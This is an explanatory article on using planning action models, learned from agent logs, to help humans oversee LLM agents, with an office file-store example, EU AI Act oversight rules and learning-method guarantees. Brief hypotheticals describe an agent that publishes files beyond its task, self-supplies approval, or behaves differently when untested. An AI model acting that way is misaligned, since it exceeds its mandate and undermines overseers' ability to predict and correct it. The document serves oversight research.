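# Action-Model Learning and Explainable Planning as Tools for Overseeing AI Agents

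## Planning models and what an overseer needs to know

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. The program uses an action model, which lists each action's preconditions (the conditions it needs) and effects (the changes it makes). Engineers have traditionally written these models by hand. Since the 1990s, researchers have also developed methods for learning them from records of past behaviour or by questioning an agent. Since 2017, they have developed methods for explaining a plan to someone whose understanding of the agent is wrong.

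Action-model learning and explainable planning may be useful for overseeing agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-trained neural networks behind current chatbots. The people responsible for such an agent usually cannot read its internals. A short list of the results it can bring about, with the conditions and consequences of each, would help them a good deal if it were accurate and understandable. An action model has roughly this form. It is less clear whether the methods for obtaining one would work for LLM agents, because planning researchers developed them mostly for robots, puzzles and simulated worlds, on assumptions that an LLM agent may break.

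### States, actions and plans

The standard form of action model goes back to STRIPS, a program for planning a robot's movements at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes each of the robot's operations by a name with parameters, a precondition, and effects. The effects are an "add list" of statements that become true and a "delete list" of statements that may no longer be true. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, followed in 1998, when a planning competition's committee wanted a common notation for its problems. PDDL has since grown a great deal, but most planners support only the STRIPS part of it or a small extension, according to the Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*.

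A small office file store is enough to show how such a model works. It holds two files, `report` and `ledger`, and four predicates describe them. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of objects:

- approved(f): the store has a mark of approval on file f
- backed-up(f): a second copy of f exists
- small(f): f is below some size limit
- public(f): anyone can read f

The letter f is a placeholder. Planning researchers call an expression with placeholders, such as approved(f), lifted. They call it grounded when named objects replace the placeholders, as in approved(report). *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as the set of grounded predicates that are true at a given moment. Under its closed-world assumption, anything missing from the set is false. The set {small(report)} therefore completely describes the store. The report is small but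 not approved, backed up or public, and the ledger has none of the four properties.

The store offers three actions. Approve(f) has no precondition and makes approved(f) true. Back-up(f) has none either and makes backed-up(f) true. Publish(f) requires both approved(f) and backed-up(f), and it makes the file public. In PDDL, publish looks like this:

```
(:action publish
  :parameters   (?f - file)
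  :precondition (and (approved ?f) (backed-up ?f))
  :effect       (public ?f))
```

The question mark identifies f as a parameter, and "- file" restricts it to objects of type file. Publish deletes no facts. When an action does delete a fact, its PDDL effect includes the negation of that fact. In an example from Chen and colleagues, moving a dog from the bedroom to the kitchen adds in(dog, kitchen) and deletes in(dog, bedroom).

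The rule for running an action is short. Write pre(a), add(a) and del(a) for the preconditions, additions and deletions of a grounded action a, and s for the current state. The action is applicable if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if every precondition is in the state. The next state is then s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of grounded actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in a state where the goal holds. With {small(report)} as the start and public(report) as the goal, the following three steps form a plan:

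| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | {small(report)} |
| 1 | approve(report) | none | {small(report), approved(report)} |
| 2 | back-up(report) | none | {small(report), approved(report), backed-up(report)} |
| 3 | publish(report) | approved(report) and backed-up(report), both present | {small(report), approved(report), backed-up(report), public(report)} |

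Steps 1 and 2 could change places. Publish could not come any earlier, because one of its preconditions would be missing.

A trace is a record of such a run. A full trace contains every action and every state in the table, while a partial one might contain only the three action names. Methods that learn action models have to recover the definition of publish from traces. If every published file in the traces is small, these methods have no direct evidence on whether small(f) is a requirement.

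Lifting keeps these models compact. Two files and four predicates give eight grounded predicates and 2⁸ = 256 conceivable states. A thousand files would give 4,000 grounded predicates and 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ conceivable states, but the same three action descriptions would cover them all, and an overseer could read those in a minute.

By convention, anything that an action's effects do not mention stays as it was. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this rule because an earlier theorem-proving system by Green needed a special axiom for every relation that an action leaves alone, such as the position of a box when the robot moves without it. The convention saves a great deal of work, but it also means that leaving out an effect amounts to claiming that it does not happen. If the store's real publish command also emails all subscribers, the four-line definition above is incomplete, and fixing it requires first adding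 a predicate for emails.

Names can mislead too. The Australian National University's guide explains that predicates have no intrinsic meaning, and that only the actions and the initial state determine when they are true. A planner would find the same plan if "approved" were renamed "p17" throughout. But a human reader who sees "approved" among the preconditions of publish may well assume that a manager has to sign off. In this store, approve has no precondition and is open to whoever operates the tools, so an agent can supply the approval itself. An overseer who reads only the definition of publish would miss this.

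### The environment, the agent and the human's picture of the agent

Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) intended PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain: which predicates there are, which actions are possible and what they do. They deliberately left out "advice", meaning annotations about which actions to use for which goals. The definition of publish is physics in this sense. It describes how the environment responds to a primitive action, a single command from the agent, and it holds no matter who issues the command or why.

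A capability model describes what a particular agent will achieve when somebody gives it a task. It covers the results the agent brings about through its own planning, the conditions under which it succeeds, and the other outcomes that may follow. Because it describes both the agent and its environment, two agents in the same file store can have quite different capability models.

A human's beliefs about the agent can also be modelled. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats the human's model of an agent as separate from the agent's actual goals and capabilities. It calls the agent's actual model "executable", since the agent can carry out the plans that follow from it. The human's version is a model of expectation, and plans that follow from it may fail. For example, a supervisor who believes that publishing needs only approval will expect approve(report)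 followed by publish(report) to work. That plan fails, and the supervisor may find the agent's back-up step pointless or, if the report is confidential, suspicious.

It is easy to slide from the environment to the agent, because an accurate list of actions looks like a list of what the agent can do. Suppose that an overseer holds the three action descriptions and that they are exactly right. The store is in the state {small(report)}, and three agents each receive the task of making the report public:

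- Agent A runs approve, back-up and publish on the report, and stops.
- Agent B runs approve and then publish, receives an error message, and replies that publication is impossible.
- Agent C publishes the report as A did, then approves, backs up and publishes the ledger as well, having taken the task to cover the whole folder.

The environment model is correct at every step of all three runs. It gives the result of each command but contains nothing about which commands an agent will choose.

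The preconditions of an action can also differ from the conditions under which an agent succeeds. Imagine an agent D that backs up only small files. D succeeds with the report and fails with the ledger, so an accurate description of D has to include small(f) as a condition for getting a file published, even though small(f) is not in the definition of publish. Meanwhile, approved(f) is a precondition of publish but not a condition for D's success, because D runs approve itself when approval is missing. An overseer who copied the preconditions of publish into a description of D would therefore omit small(f) and wrongly include approved(f).

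The environment model usefully limits what any agent can do. No action changes small(f), which leaves three changeable predicates for each file and 2⁶ = 64 combinations for the two files. A file must be approved and backed up before it becomes public, and no action removes an approval or a back-up, so only five of the eight combinations for each file are reachable from the starting state, or 25 of the 64 for both files. An agent with no other tools cannot reach the remaining 39, however capable or badly behaved it is. But the report is public in five of the 25 reachable states, which differ only in what has happened to the ledger, from nothing to publication. Agents A and C each end in one of these five states, so a check that the report is public would pass both.

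For a classical planning program, the gap between a model of the environment and a model of the agent is much narrower. The planning model that Sreedharan and colleagues use contains the actions, their costs, the initial state and the goal. An overseer who knows all of these, and knows that the program always returns a lowest-cost plan, can predict nearly all of its behavior. If the three actions have equal costs, the lowest-cost plan for public(report) has three steps, and the only uncertainty is whether approve or back-up comes first. These assumptions rule out agents B, C and D, which is perhaps why planning researchers could often treat a model of the actions as a model of the agent.

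### LLM agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an LLM agent as a large language model plus software that lets it work in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through the available tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The harness is the software that runs this loop, translating the model's output into actions and the outcomes into input for the model. It may also stop at checkpoints where a person must approve an action. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools and services, or to aids such as a memory.

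In the file store, the model might begin the loop by requesting to run publish on the report. The harness runs the command, the store returns an error because no back-up exists, and the harness passes the error text back to the model. The model then requests a back-up, followed by a second request to publish. Each tool call is a primitive action, and PDDL can describe its preconditions and effects as before. STRIPS treats the failed call as inapplicable, whereas the real store returns a message that the agent may learn from.

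The loop does not, however, require an explicit goal, a table of costs or a search for the lowest-cost plan, any of which an overseer could inspect. The language model chooses the next command, and Reid and colleagues describe such models as uneven and not very dependable. They write that capabilities are "jagged", high in some areas and lower in others, that LLMs can lose track of a task over long contexts, and that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change what the models do. Reid and colleagues also distinguish the ability to succeed under given conditions from consistent success over repeated trials, and argue that consistency matters more in many settings.

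This has two consequences for anyone writing a capability model of such an agent. First, the model will need probabilities, because "publishes a small file when asked, in nine attempts out of ten" is a more plausible entry than a flat yes or no. Planning languages can express this, and Chen and colleagues point to PPDDL, an extension of PDDL that attaches probabilities to sets of effects. The second consequence is harder to deal with. If success depends on how the user phrased the request, no condition built from the predicates approved, backed-up, small and public can capture when the agent succeeds, because none of them describes phrasing.

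### What an overseer asks

An overseer of the agent in the file store would want to know whether it can get a file published, and whether it can do so without anyone else's approval. They would also want to know under what conditions it succeeds, since an agent that can publish only small files needs different supervision from one that can publish files of any size. They would ask about side effects, such as a ledger becoming public along with the report, and whether any of these answers has changed since the last check.

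Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar requirement for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor its operation, and detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. An agent that publishes office files would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so the article is better evidence of what legislators think an overseer needs than of a legal duty that applies to most LLM agents.

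The article prescribes no format for this understanding, and an action model would be only one candidate. The requirement applies to the person's understanding, so in the terms used above, the human's model of the agent has to match the agent's real capabilities. A capability model would therefore have to be accurate, and the overseer would have to interpret it correctly. The same paragraph lists automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, as something overseers should remain aware of. A neat summary of an agent's abilities could encourage such overreliance.

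None of this applies yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because of the product legislation in Annex I. According to the recitals, the reasons were late technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

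Whether a system has changed also matters legally. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk requirements will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For an LLM agent, a significant change may be hard to define. A developer can replace the language model or rewrite a paragraph of its instructions without changing any of the tools. The definitions of approve, back-up and publish would then still be exactly right, even though agent A might have turned into agent C.

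## Learning action models from recorded behaviour, from the 1990s onward

Learning an action model from recorded behaviour is easiest when the record contains the complete state before and after every action. Since the 1990s, researchers have learned models from increasingly incomplete records, first with some of the states missing, then with all of them missing, and recently with parts of the actions missing too.

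### Learning from complete records

Suppose that nobody has documented approve, back-up and publish, but that the office store has logged how an agent handled two small files, the report and a memo. The log shows which of the four predicates were true of the file before each command, and which became true afterwards:

| Command | True of the file beforehand | Newly true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
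| approve(report) | small | approved |
| back-up(report) | small, approved | backed-up |
| publish(report) | small, approved, backed-up | public |
| back-up(memo) | small | backed-up |
| approve(memo) | small, backed-up | approved |
| publish(memo) | small, backed-up, approved | public |

A program can learn an action's effects by comparing the states before and after it. Both runs of publish add public(f) and change nothing else. For the preconditions, the program keeps every predicate that was true each time the action ran. Bonet and Geffner (2026) still treat this rule as standard in *Representation learning to act and plan*. The memo had a back-up when the agent approved it, but the report did not, so backed-up(f) cannot be a precondition of approve. For publish, the rule keeps approved(f), backed-up(f) and small(f).

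The real command does not require small(f). The learned model keeps it as a precondition because every file in the log happened to be small. A thousand more small files would not remove it, but one successful publication of a large file would. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic limit of learning from successful runs, which show what was true when an action ran but not what the action needed. If a predicate is true before every run and stays true, the log is equally consistent with the action requiring it and with it being irrelevant.

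This matters for oversight because the agent itself produces the log. Agent D, which backs up only small files, will never publish a large one, so a model learned from D's log will always list both approved(f) and small(f) as preconditions of publish. That description is wrong about the environment, because the store does not require small(f), and wrong about the agent, because D's success does not depend on approved(f).

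A model with a spurious precondition rules out some plans that would have worked, but it does not permit plans that fail. Safe learning methods make use of this property.

Some of the early systems generalised in a similar way. Arora, Fiorino and colleagues, in *A review of learning planning action models*, describe OBSERVER (1996) as a conservative learner that moved from specific conditions to general ones as it received examples. It could also learn negated preconditions, but incomplete or incorrect domain knowledge could mislead it. EXPO (1992) went from general to specific, starting with an incomplete model and running experiments to find missing preconditions and effects. LIVE revised its rules when its predictions failed and could work out predicates it had not been given, but it explored by brute force. A system that can experiment could try publishing a large file, but most of the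 later methods below cannot do this because they work from a finished log.

### When some of the states are missing

Logs rarely describe every state in full. SLAF (Simultaneous Learning and Filtering), which Amir introduced in 2005, deals with this by keeping track of every explanation that still fits the log. *Learning Action Models from Plan Traces with Disordered Actions, Parallel Actions* (Zhuo, Peng and Kambhampati, 2019) describes it as tractable and exact.

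Suppose the log shows that publish(report) succeeded, but not whether a back-up existed. A back-up may or may not have existed, and publish may or may not require one, which gives four combinations. Filtering removes only the combination in which publish requires a back-up and none existed. If an auditor later establishes that there was no back-up, the only combination left is the one in which publish does not require one.

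Exact filtering leaves open whether small(f) is required, since it keeps both the models that require it and the models that do not. But its output can be a large set of models. Three actions and four predicates already allow 2¹² = 4,096 choices of preconditions, before considering any effects. SLAF represents such a set by a logical formula, which would be harder for an overseer to read than a four-line definition.

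ARMS, which Yang, Wu and Jiang published in 2007, learns a single model from a set of action sequences with partial or no information about the states in between. It treats each possible entry in the model, such as "public(f) is an effect of publish", as a true-or-false variable. It derives weighted constraints on these variables from this data, then uses a weighted MAX-SAT solver to search for the assignment that satisfies the greatest total weight of constraints.

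Zhuo and colleagues use the same framework and repeat two of ARMS's rules. An action may not add a fact that is already one of its preconditions, and it may delete only facts that are among its preconditions. Their method, AMDN, adds constraints for unreliable logs. For example, if a fact was absent at the start and present later, some action in between must have added it. In the report's log, that makes public(f) an effect of approve, back-up or publish. A second log that stopped after the first two commands, with the file still private, would suggest that publish adds it. One model in their paper describes driving a truck from y to z. Its precondition is that the truck is at y, and its effects are that the truck is at z and no longer at y.

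Weights are useful when a log contains mistakes, because the solver can violate a few constraints to satisfy the rest. AMDN also allows for actions recorded in the wrong order, and uses 40 features of each pair of actions to estimate how likely a swap is. However, if a predicate appears often enough before an action, AMDN treats it as a likely precondition, so in the office store it too would favour small(f). Arora and colleagues note that ARMS cannot learn models with quantifiers or implications, so it could not learn a rule that every file in a folder needs approval before any of them goes public.

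FAMA (Aineto, Celorrio and Onaindia, 2019) turns the learning task into a planning problem. Some steps of the plan fill in the preconditions and effects of the unknown actions, and others run the recorded behaviour through the resulting model. Any solution an ordinary planner finds contains a model that fits the record. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) says that FAMA can sometimes work from the initial and final states alone.

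With so little information, many models will fit. Even with the three commands known, the report's first and last states fit a model in which approve and back-up do nothing and publish adds all three facts. Xi and colleagues also point out that FAMA needs its information to be certain. It cannot give uncertain information a weight such as 0.8, so one false log entry may leave the planner with no solution or a wrong one.

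### Learning from actions alone

All of these methods except LIVE start from a given list of predicates. LOCM, which Cresswell, McCluskey and West first presented in 2009, needs neither predicates nor states. Its input is a set of action sequences such as approve(report), back-up(report), publish(report).

LOCM builds a state machine for each type of object, which is a diagram of a few states linked by actions. Its central step is to treat the state after one action on an object as the state before the next action on that object. From the report's sequence alone, LOCM would build a chain of four states linked by approve, back-up and publish. An overseer could read this chain easily, but it wrongly suggests that approval has to come before the back-up.

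In the memo's sequence the back-up came first, so the state after approve must now be both the state before back-up (from the report) and the state before publish (from the memo). The state after back-up must also be the state before approve and before publish. These equations merge all the states before publication into one. Approve and back-up both start and end in that state, and publish leads out of it, so the learned publish action requires neither approval nor a back-up. An overseer who relied on this model would believe that an agent can publish unapproved files.

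This happens because a single machine has to represent two independent facts about a file. LOCM2, its successor, allows several machines for one object and uses a heuristic to choose among the possible solutions. It is still unclear when such systems succeed. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025) presents a small domain in which one action uses up two facts that two other actions supply. LOCM finds either fact but not both, because one is enough to explain why the action cannot run twice in a row.

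LOCM and LOCM2 also do not learn properties that never change. No command changes a file's size, so neither system can learn small(f) as a spurious precondition. But they would also fail to learn this precondition if publish really did accept only small files.

### SIFT

Gösgens and colleagues use the same kind of input for their method, SIFT, but prove conditions under which it works. SIFT identifies a predicate by the actions that change it. A candidate predicate, which they call a feature, is a pair ⟨k, B⟩, where k is the number of objects it applies to and B is a set of action patterns. A pattern consists of an action's name and the positions of the relevant objects among its arguments. For example, pick[1] refers to the first argument of a pick action.

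SIFT assumes that the hidden domain is "well-formed", meaning that no action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Each pattern in B must therefore have a fixed sign, positive if it makes the predicate true and negative if it makes it false. When two patterns affect the same fact, with no other change to it in between, they must have opposite signs.

The paper illustrates the test with an agent that picks up an object, moves to another cell, drops the object and picks it up again. The feature ⟨1, {pick[1], drop[1]}⟩ is a property of the object that only picking and dropping can change. The relevant actions are pick, drop and pick, so the signs can alternate, and SIFT accepts the feature, which corresponds to the object being held. The feature ⟨1, {pick[1]}⟩ is a property that only picking can change. SIFT rejects it because the relevant actions are then two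 picks in a row, and pick[1] would need a different sign each time when it can have only one.

Each such check takes time proportional to the length of the record. There could still be too many features to check, so SIFT reduces their number by working out which arguments can refer to the same type of object. In Gripper, a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms, this step and a fixed ordering of the types cut the number of two-object features from 16,383 to 12. The accepted features become the predicates of the learned model. SIFT then works out when each predicate was true and finds each action's preconditions by the rule used for the office log, keeping whatever held every time the action was taken.

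Gösgens and colleagues prove two main results. First, if the records start from the same initial state and together cover the relevant facts, every recorded sequence can run in the learned model. Under the same conditions, if a recorded sequence leads to a point where some other recorded action is impossible in the real domain, that action is also impossible in the learned model. Second, some finite set of records always suffices to learn a model equivalent to the hidden one, provided the records also show when two sequences pass through the same state. An experimenter can get this information by resetting a simulator, but an ordinary log usually lacks it. There is no general way to tell whether a given set is sufficient. The researchers say that checking this is not simple and may even be undecidable, so they tested it empirically.

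The SIFT experiments used 14 standard domains and checked each learned model on larger problems. In 12 domains, five random sequences of between 25 and 800 actions each were enough for a perfect score. With one sequence instead of five, only 36% of the learned models passed in Delivery, the pick-and-drop domain above, and 44% in Logistics. The largest input was a complete map of a Logistics problem with 648,648 transitions, which SIFT processed in about three and a half hours, including the tests. Earlier SAT-based methods could handle only a few hundred states.

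The two failures were Grid, where 0% of the models learned from plain action sequences passed, and Sokoban, where 4% did. Both domains have dead ends, and random sequences tend to get stuck in them before covering much of the domain's behaviour. Adding an action that reverses the move into a dead end, such as pulling a box in Sokoban, solved the problem. Plain sequences can never be enough for Grid, because an agent opens each lock only once, so the record cannot show that opening it from another side would lead to the same state.

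SIFT assumes that actions are well-formed, which would cause trouble on an office log. An agent can run approve twice on the same file, and the second run changes nothing. If the two runs are adjacent, SIFT has to reject every feature that involves approve, because the sign of approve would have to differ from itself. The learned model of publish would then not require approval. Such repeated commands are common in ordinary software. A single wrongly recorded action can also eliminate a correct predicate, although Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a feature only after several contradictions.

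SIFT does not answer the question about small files either. For properties that never change, it lists the objects each action has run on. Given the log above, the list for publish would contain the report and the memo, and the user would have to specify whether the ledger belongs there.

The learned predicates are also hard for an overseer to read, because they are identified only by patterns of actions, not names, and there can be many of them. In the sliding-tile puzzle, SIFT finds 26 predicates, while the hidden model has two that change. The other 24 are correct but redundant, and include whether the blank is to the right of a given position. Somebody has to work out what the predicates mean and write it down.

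### When the actions are incomplete too

SIFT needs every action to name all the objects it affects. A move in the sliding-tile puzzle would have to name the tile, its old cell and its new cell, although a player only chooses a direction, such as "up" or "left". Commands in office software can also leave out the objects they affect, since a save command usually acts on whichever document is open.

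*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) presents SYNTH, which learns action models from logs that leave out some of the actions' arguments. SYNTH needs the predicates and states, but it can fill in a missing argument by searching for a condition that exactly one object meets each time the action runs. For the action "up" in the sliding-tile puzzle, it can first identify the blank cell, then the adjacent cell from which a tile can move up, and finally the tile in that cell. The logs in the experiments contained, on average, about half of the original arguments. From one random run in each of 14 domains, SYNTH learned models that passed every test.

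SYNTH can also learn invalid conditions from coincidences in the training data, which is the same problem as with small(f). This happened with small boards in the version of the puzzle that has separate row and column coordinates, so the researchers had to use a 5×5 board.

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, combine the two approaches. Their SIFT+ learns from traces that contain no states and only some of the action arguments. In the Delivery domain with one agent, it can learn from commands that include the destination for a move, the object for a pick-up, and no arguments for a drop. It first discovers a predicate that is true of exactly one cell at a time, the agent's position, and uses this to fill in other arguments. SIFT+ learned correct models in every domain tested from traces with on average 55% of the arguments,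 but Driverlog, a transport domain, took about 31 hours. SYNTH+ also accepts observations of selected predicates.

The completeness proof for SIFT+ assumes that the missing pieces do not depend on each other in a circle and that an agent can always return to the initial state. The office store violates the second condition because no command withdraws a publication. That condition is not necessary, however, and SIFT+ learned some domains that violate it.

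Bonet and Geffner report on DIAS, a neural network method that receives complete states but only the names of the actions. It learned 12 of 13 domains accurately in most of ten runs, and failed every time on Satellite, where several actions can explain the same change. They also give an example that neither SYNTH nor DIAS can handle, an agent that occupies two cells of a grid instead of one. The dynamics are easy to describe in words, but these methods cannot express them in the required form using the given predicates.

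### Learning from images

If the record consists of images, a program also has to recognise the state. Latplan learns from pairs of images without being given any predicates, but Xi and colleagues describe its models as uninterpretable and limited to a fixed set of objects. ROSAME, which they presented in 2024, produces readable models that also apply to other objects, but it needs a person to supply the predicates and a record of which actions the agent took.

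Their 2026 method removes the need to observe actions. Neural networks estimate the states, the actions and the model together. Errors in one estimate can reinforce errors in the others, so at regular intervals an optimisation program takes three or four records and finds the nearest logically consistent account of them, which the networks then train on. The method recovered the true model in all six test settings, except that the names it gave to actions were arbitrary, and it identified between 81% and 100% of individual actions. The records were short, at three to nine steps, and the researchers supplied the predicates, the objects, the number and types of each action's arguments, and the complete first and last states.

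Kikaj and colleagues study images in which part of the scene is hidden. Their system, NeSyAM, follows whole sequences of possible states, so evidence from earlier or later images can make up for a hidden detail. Across the six test domains, the correct models contained 90 preconditions and effects. NeSyAM recovered all 90 from clear images and about 88 when random regions were hidden, while the number recovered by the image version of ROSAME fell from 87 to 61.

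The tests also included 101 pairs in which the action and the predicate were unrelated. Even with clear images, NeSyAM recognised only about 28 of these as unrelated, against about 96 for ROSAME. Kikaj and colleagues attribute most of NeSyAM's errors to the ambiguity between required and irrelevant predicates. ROSAME is built to prefer calling such a predicate a precondition, which worked well in these domains but would favour treating small(f) as a precondition in the office store. Kikaj and colleagues suggest a preference for "irrelevant" instead, or records in which the unrelated predicate is sometimes false, which in the office store again means publishing a large file.

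### What each method must be given

For an overseer, the most important difference between these methods is probably whether people supply the list of predicates or the method invents them. A model learned with supplied predicates uses familiar words, but it cannot represent anything outside the list, such as an email to subscribers. If the method invents the predicates, somebody has to interpret the result.

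| Method | Actions in the record | States in the record | Predicates and other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBSERVER | Complete | Complete | Supplied, with practice problems |
| EXPO | Complete, plus its own experiments | Complete | Supplied, with a partial model |
| LIVE | Complete, plus its own exploration | Complete | Supplied, but can infer hidden ones |
| SLAF | Complete | Partial | Supplied |
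| ARMS | Complete | Partial or none between actions | Supplied |
| AMDN | Complete, possibly in the wrong order | Partial, possibly wrong | Supplied |
| FAMA | Complete, partial or none | Sometimes only first and last | Supplied; all information must be certain |
| LOCM, LOCM2 | Complete | None | Invented |
| SIFT | Complete, with all arguments | None | Invented; every effect must change something |
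| SYNTH | Some arguments missing | Complete for the supplied predicates | Supplied, though some redundant ones may be missing |
| SIFT+ | Some arguments missing | None, but shows when states coincide | Invented |
| SYNTH+ | Some arguments missing | Selected predicates only | Partly supplied, partly invented |
| DIAS | Names only | Complete | Supplied, for one or two objects each |
| Latplan | None | Pairs of images | Invented, not readable |
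| ROSAME | Complete | Clear images and the final state | Supplied |
| Xi and colleagues' 2026 method | None | Clear images, with first and last states | Supplied, with objects and action signatures |
| NeSyAM | Complete | Partly hidden images and the final state | Supplied |

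## What a learned model can guarantee: safe learning since 2017

A model can fit every entry in a log and still produce plans that fail. Suppose a learned definition of publish has the right effect but no preconditions. It is consistent with every successful publication in the log, but a planner using it would try to publish the report immediately and get an error. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) uses a model like this to show the limits of methods such as FAMA and LOCM, which guarantee at most that the model is consistent with the log.

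*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers settings in which a plan must not fail, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient, so the learner cannot experiment. It receives only records of plans that worked and must return a model whose plans are guaranteed to work too.

### Keeping every precondition the log has not ruled out

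Take all the recorded runs of an action a, and write s for the state before a run and s′ for the state after it. Stern and Juba observe that the runs limit the action's true preconditions and effects from both sides:

- ∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s
- ⋃ (s′ ∖ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

An action's true preconditions may include any, all or none of the facts that held before every run. Its true effects include every observed change and may include other facts that held after every run. The safe model treats all the possible preconditions as required and only the observed changes as effects. This method and its extensions are called SAM, for safe action-model learning.

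The rule for preconditions is the familiar one from the office log, except that SAM also keeps facts that were false before every run. The log of the report and the memo gives this model:

| Action | Preconditions in the safe model | True preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve(f) | small, not approved, not public | none | approved |
| back-up(f) | small, not backed-up, not public | none | backed-up |
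| publish(f) | small, approved, backed-up, not public | approved, backed-up | public |

The safe model rules out all three commands for large files, although the store would accept them and agent A could publish a large file.

Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if, whenever it allows an action in a state, the true model also allows the action there and gives the same next state. The first half of their proof shows that the true model allows the action. The learned preconditions include all the true ones, so any state that satisfies the learned preconditions also satisfies the true ones.

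The second half concerns effects that never appeared in the log. Suppose the real publish command also compresses large files, making small(f) true. Every file in the log was already small, so the learned model lacks this effect. But the model also requires small(f) before publishing, so in every state where it allows publish, compression changes nothing and the prediction is still correct. An overseer who deleted small(f) from the definition as unnecessary would lose the guarantee.

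Juba and colleagues prove that no other safe model consistent with the same log allows more plans than SAM's. A method that allowed large files on this evidence could not guarantee that its model was safe.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The log must be free of errors and show every predicate, and each action must always have the same effects in the same state. The guarantee also covers only the listed predicates, so a safe model of the store could still leave out the emails to subscribers.

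A planner can accept these omissions in return for plans that never fail, but an overseer who read the safe model as a list of the agent's limits would wrongly conclude that the agent cannot publish large files.

### Two meanings of "safe"

A safe model guarantees that a plan will run as predicted, but not that the result will be harmless. If the report is confidential, the model correctly predicts that the plan to approve, back up and publish it will leak it, and the plan is still safe in Stern and Juba's sense.

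*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) defines "safe" in the more usual way. Under its definition, a plan is safe if it is feasible and triggers no more than a set number of dangers. Someone must specify the dangers before they can be counted. In the office store, that would mean adding a predicate such as confidential(f) and a rule that publishing a confidential file is dangerous.

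*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) argues that a planner with a safe model can enforce ordinary safety rules in advance, with some assurance that the rules will also hold during execution. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) calls this kind of model safety "soundness", a term less likely to mislead.

### How many recorded runs are enough

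With no log at all, SAM returns a model that allows nothing. This is perfectly safe and useless, so Stern and Juba also ask how much data the learner needs before its model can solve most tasks. They show that the following number m of recorded plans is sufficient:

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

- |X| is the number of state variables, and d is the largest number of values that any of them can take.
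- |A| is the number of grounded actions.
- ε is the acceptable share of new solvable tasks for which the learned model has no plan.
- δ is the acceptable probability that the log is unrepresentative and the model misses a larger share.

The store with two files has eight true-or-false variables and six grounded actions, so |X| = 8, d = 2 and |A| = 6. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first factor is about 166.4 and the second about 15.9, which gives 2,647 recorded plans. This is a worst case, and the log needed in practice may be far smaller.

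To prove the guarantee for new tasks, Stern and Juba assume that the recorded tasks and the new task are drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution, in which each task is paired with a plan that solves it. They then consider the plan paired with the new task, which the learner has not seen. With probability at least 1 − ε/2, this plan uses only actions common enough to appear in the log, and with probability at least 1 − ε/2, it satisfies all the learned preconditions. Both conditions therefore hold with probability at least 1 − ε, in which case the planner can find at least this plan.

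Neither step works for a task of a different kind from those recorded. If all 2,647 recorded plans dealt with small files and the next task concerns a large one, the 95% figure does not apply and the model yields no plan. It will not yield a wrong plan, because the proof of safety covers every state. However, the proof assumes that the store has not changed since the log was recorded. For a description of the agent, it would also have to assume that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

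Even for familiar tasks, the absence of a plan is weak evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose that 90% of tasks are solvable and the learned model misses 5% of those. Out of 1,000 tasks, a planner using the model finds no plan for 45 that are solvable and 100 that are not, so almost a third of the tasks without a plan are solvable. This calculation follows a formula in the 2017 paper. Stern and Juba add that if the planner that produced the log could not solve some tasks itself, the bound describes only how well the learned model matches that planner.

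### Lifted actions, gaps in the log and conditional effects

The 2017 method treats publish(report) and publish(ledger) as unrelated actions. For a store with a thousand files, its bound is about 334 million recorded plans. Juba and colleagues learn one lifted definition from all the files together, and their bound does not depend on the number of objects:

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · K + ln(1/δ))

K is the number of ways to apply the predicates to the actions' parameters. In the office store, each of four predicates can apply to the single parameter of each of three actions, so K = 12 and the bound is 588 plans for any number of files. The factor ln 3 appears because a precondition can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. The 2017 proof appears to omit the third case, but correcting this changes only a constant, and 2,647 plans are still enough in the two-file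 example.

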